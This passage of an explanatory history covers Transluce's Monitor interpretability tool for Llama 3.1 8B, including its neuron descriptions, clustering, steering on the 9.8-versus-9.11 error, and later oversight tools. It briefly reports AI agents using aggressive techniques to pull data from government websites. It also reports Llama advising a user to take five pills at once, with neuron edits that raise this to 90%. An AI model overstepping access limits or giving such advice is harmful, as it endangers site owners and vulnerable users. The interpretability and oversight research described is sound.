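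One neuron in the last layer shows why it helps to sample several descriptions. The texts that activate it most include English in capital letters, Russian and Italian, and have no common subject. Four of the five sampled descriptions, including official documentation and mentions of stability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth was that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", and it scored 0.86. A single sample would probably have produced one of the vague, low-scoring descriptions.

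Labelling the whole model cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. To keep the cost down, Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B itself to predict the activations instead of using a large model for scoring. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert, who was one of the researchers.

This comparison favours the software, which chose from 25 descriptions per neuron while the expert wrote roughly three. The scoring model was also trained on descriptions in the software's style. When a general-purpose model did the scoring instead, the automatic descriptions still averaged higher, at 0.38 against 0.34. They are therefore probably about as good as those of a careful person who spends three or four minutes on each neuron, though not necessarily good in absolute terms.

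The scoring used 20 top excerpts and only five random ones, so it seldom catches a description that is too broad, a weakness Huang, Geiger and colleagues had already found in OpenAI's scoring. Choi and colleagues ran into this problem when using Monitor in pilot experiments, because steering needs descriptions that also predict where a neuron stays inactive. They also noticed that a neuron can matter for an answer even when its activation is well below its maximum, and that its description may not apply at that level.

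### Grouping neurons by what their descriptions mean

Several hundred descriptions are a lot to read, so Monitor groups them. It converts each description into a vector, called an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors, and then clusters the vectors. "Chapter and verse numbers in scripture" and "citations of biblical passages" would fall into one cluster even though they share no words. Transluce calls this part the AI linter, after the programs that flag suspicious lines in code.

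For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the clusters suggest where the mistake might come from. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that treated the numbers as verses might put 9.11 higher. Treating them as dates could have the same effect, because September 11, often written 9/11, comes after September 8. The acceleration due to gravity is about 9.8 metres per second squared, but this association doesn't obviously favour either answer.

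A user who had to think of these possibilities alone might well have missed the Bible. This is the best argument for adding automatic summaries to the descriptions, since a person could read any one of these descriptions without learning that dozens of similar neurons were active.

However, the grouping can only be as good as the descriptions. Neurons with similar descriptions can also have opposite effects on the output, so switching off the whole group might change little. Choi and colleagues report that the linter sometimes failed to produce informative clusters, and suggest letting users guide it towards the concepts they want to explore.

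### Does removing the Bible correct the arithmetic?

To edit the model, the user types a phrase. Monitor finds the neurons whose descriptions match it best, 500 by default, and sets their activations to zero. That is about one neuron in 900. Because a single corrected answer could be luck, Transluce tested the edit on 1,280 comparisons between numbers and reported the results in *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface*:

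| Neurons switched off | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54% to 57% |
| Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| A combined set | 79% in one place in the write-up, 77% in another |

The unaltered model did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons corrected a net of about 270 answers. With this many comparisons, chance would typically move the figure by only a point or two, so the improvement is real. The two figures for the combined set differ by about 26 answers, but by either figure the additional neurons added little to the improvement.

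The meaning of the improvement is less certain. According to the write-up, the intervention could be overfitted, and other explanations are possible. Overfitting is a concern because the search for neurons began with the model's mistake in comparing 9.8 and 9.11. An edit that helps with numbers like these might do nothing for other arithmetic, or might damage answers that the test did not cover.

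The "bible" neurons may not be about the Bible. Choi and colleagues mention some in Monitor that were active on texts with no biblical content. A neuron that responds to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark would fire strongly on "John 3:16", and the texts that activate it most could easily lead to a description about scripture. It would also fire on dates, section headings and software versions, and in all of these 9.11 comes after 9.8.

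One could test this by asking the altered model whether software version 9.8 or 9.11 is newer. The edit should make this answer worse if the neurons generally lead the model to read the digits after the point as a whole number, and should have no effect if they carry only knowledge of the Bible. The gain from 55% to 76% would stand either way, but only a lack of effect would support the explanation based on Bible verses.

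The random neurons are a useful control because they show that removing 500 neurons doesn't by itself improve arithmetic. But most neurons are nearly inactive on any given text, so zeroing them has almost no effect. A stricter control would have used neurons with unrelated descriptions that were as active on these questions as the Bible-verse neurons.

Setting activations to zero is also somewhat arbitrary. Arora and colleagues, some of them at Transluce, warn that it can push activations outside their normal range, and they mainly used average values in their own tests. The improved answers in Monitor's case are hard to attribute to general disruption, but the size of the effect might depend on the value chosen.

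### Earlier tools that let users change a model

People could steer a network from an interface well before 2024. In an early example, *GAN Dissection* (2018), David Bau and colleagues studied networks that generate photographs. They matched individual units with things in the pictures, such as trees or doors, by checking where each unit was active. They then switched units off or on to see whether the trees disappeared or new doors appeared.

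Their online demo, GANPaint, turned this experiment into a drawing program. The user chose a word such as "tree" from a short menu and brushed over part of a picture, and the software activated the units for trees in that area. The chosen object did not always appear. A door appeared readily on a building's wall but not in the sky, which suggested that the output of later layers also depends on the surroundings.

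GANPaint already had the main elements of Monitor's controls. In both tools, the user works with a word instead of a neuron's number, the software finds the units associated with that word, and the changed output appears immediately. GANPaint's menu was limited to things another program could recognize in a picture, whereas Monitor accepts any phrase that resembles a neuron description.

Sarah Schwettmann, who worked on Monitor's neuron descriptions, had also co-written the MILAN paper on describing vision neurons with Bau. Hendrik Strobelt of LSTMVis co-wrote *GAN Dissection* with Bau. These links make it likely that Transluce's researchers knew the earlier demo, but they don't establish that Monitor's controls came from it.

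In 2022, LM-Debugger offered a search box and on-off switches for neurons in language models. In June 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues described a chatbot dashboard that displayed the model's internal estimates of user traits, such as age and education, and let the user change them. The dashboard had only a few preset controls, but it was built for people with no interest in neurons.

Goodfire's demo for steering Llama 3 8B with sparse autoencoder features was the closest in time, released four weeks before Monitor. Goodfire trained its autoencoder on the same collection of a million chatbot conversations that Transluce used for its example texts (McGrath, 2024, *Understanding and steering Llama 3*). The teams probably arrived at similar designs independently, because the two releases were so close together.

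Transluce had a practical reason to keep using neurons, which need no extra training. Choi and colleagues argued that good descriptions made neurons useful enough for understanding a model's behaviour, and said their method would also work for features.

### The parts compared

| Part of Monitor | Nearest older design | What Monitor changed | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons ranked by activation on the user's text | LM-Debugger, 2022 | Divides by an extreme quantile for each neuron | Changed form |
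| Neurons ranked by attribution | Building Blocks interfaces, 2018 | Applies the calculation to neurons in a chat model | Close match |
| Written descriptions with scores | OpenAI's neuron viewer, 2023 | Smaller trained models, 25 candidates, both signs | Close match, with a recorded debt |
| Neurons grouped for one input | Building Blocks groups, 2018 | Groups by the meaning of descriptions, not by shared activity | Changed form |
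| A summary in words of what stands out on one input | OpenAI's topic clusters, 2023 | Covers the user's conversation, not the whole model | New |
| Neurons switched off by hand | GANPaint, 2018, and LM-Debugger | Hundreds at a time | Close match |
| Neurons chosen by a typed request | GANPaint's menu and LM-Debugger's search box | Accepts any phrase and matches it by meaning | Changed form |

The comparison supports calling automatic summaries and control by typed request Monitor's real additions, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the rest is inherited. The technique behind the summaries was not new, since OpenAI had already clustered its descriptions by topic in 2023. But those clusters covered the whole model, and a reader browsing them would have found groups about religion and dates with no hint that either was related to 9.8 and 9.11. Monitor applies the technique to the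 neurons that stand out on one input, which narrows the clusters to possible causes of the model's behavior on that input, and none of the older tools in this history did that.

Monitor's control by typed request is more an improvement on older controls than a new idea. LM-Debugger's users also typed words to find neurons, and GANPaint's users also edited many units through one word. Monitor combines the two, and because it matches by meaning, users don't have to guess the right keyword. But a user who switches off 500 neurons with one phrase is unlikely to check what else those neurons do, whereas LM-Debugger's users saw each neuron they switched on.

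Both additions depend on the written descriptions, so an error in a description affects both. If Monitor's database wrongly described a set of punctuation neurons as Bible neurons, the summary would mention the Bible, the user would type "Bible verses", and the search would find the same neurons. Steering them might well improve the answer, and the user would take this as confirmation that the description was right. The older interfaces were slower, but their users looked at the example texts or pictures themselves and were more likely to notice a wrong label.

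There is little outside evidence that Monitor helped people. One commenter on Transluce's launch letter described suppressing neurons to fix a model's letter-counting mistake. Such reports show that users could operate the controls, but people whose edits did nothing were less likely to write about them.

### Grouping by effect instead of by description

Transluce's researchers later replaced several of Monitor's parts. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues group neurons by their causes and effects, not by the wording of their descriptions. They report that the system still uses the models that Choi and colleagues trained to write and score descriptions.

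Marking the tokens where a neuron fires, as Neuroscope's pages did, can miss the words that make it fire, which may come much earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much each activation depended on the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens accounted for the activations well only in the first three layers. Before asking for a description, ADAG therefore marks the tokens that a group of neurons depends on instead of those where it fires.

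It also writes a separate description of each group's effect on the output. For eight groups of neurons involved in naming the capital of Texas, the language model's descriptions of causes scored about the same as a human expert's (0.77 and 0.78), while its descriptions of effects scored higher (0.81 and 0.65). Monitor's database had only included descriptions of what activates a neuron, so users had to study its effect through attribution and experiment.

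Arora and colleagues tried the system on a harmful answer. In the prompt, a user complains of ridiculous advice, mentions five leftover pills and says there is no time to check. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. From about 150 variants of the prompt, ADAG formed 20 groups of neurons, and the researchers then changed one group at a time and generated 50 answers for each change:

| Change | Harmful answers | Incoherent answers |
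| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28% | 5% |
| Switch off 13 neurons triggered by "pills" | 88% | 21% |
| Double 23 neurons triggered by "ridiculous" | 90% | 13% |
| Switch off 51 neurons labelled "urgent medication reminders" | 0% | 0% |

The first two edits used far fewer neurons than Monitor's default of 500 and had larger effects than the edit on the arithmetic questions. The groups also predicted how often answers were harmful, which the researchers had not set by hand. Across the variants, harmful answers were less common for prompts in which the "pills" neurons contributed more, and more common for those in which the "ridiculous" neurons did.

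In the last row, switching off 51 neurons described as concerning urgent medication stopped the harmful answers completely. Arora and colleagues concluded that the group is probably responsible for following instructions in general, so the edit may have worked for a reason other than the one in the description. The same could be true of the Bible-verse neurons, or of any others chosen for steering by their descriptions.

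### Monitor in 2026

In November 2026, Transluce's *Research* page still included Monitor as a report from October 2024, but the site's product menu contained only Docent, a tool for analyzing agents' transcripts. Transluce has not announced on the site that Monitor is closed, and it is unclear whether the hosted version still works.

Transluce's *observatory* (2024) contains the code for Monitor and for the neuron descriptions under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can run a copy. A copy needs access to Llama's weights and paid accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic, which may withdraw their services.

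Much of the lab's later work on model internals no longer displays neurons. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes two networks trained on ordinary web text. An encoder compresses a model's activations on one passage into a few active concepts, and a decoder must use those concepts to predict the text that follows. The aim is an assistant that answers questions about the model, so that a user could ask why Llama picks 9.11 instead of reading clusters and guessing.

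In July 2026, Transluce set out a plan for "Oversight Foundation Models", specialized models for testing other models and answering questions about them. The next month, it published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Both kinds of system make much greater use of typed requests than Monitor did, but their answers are harder to check because the user no longer has a list of neurons to inspect or switch off.

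Transluce has also moved towards investigating AI systems from the outside. In September 2026 it reported finding AI agents that had used aggressive techniques to get data from US and Canadian government websites. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated November 13, 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
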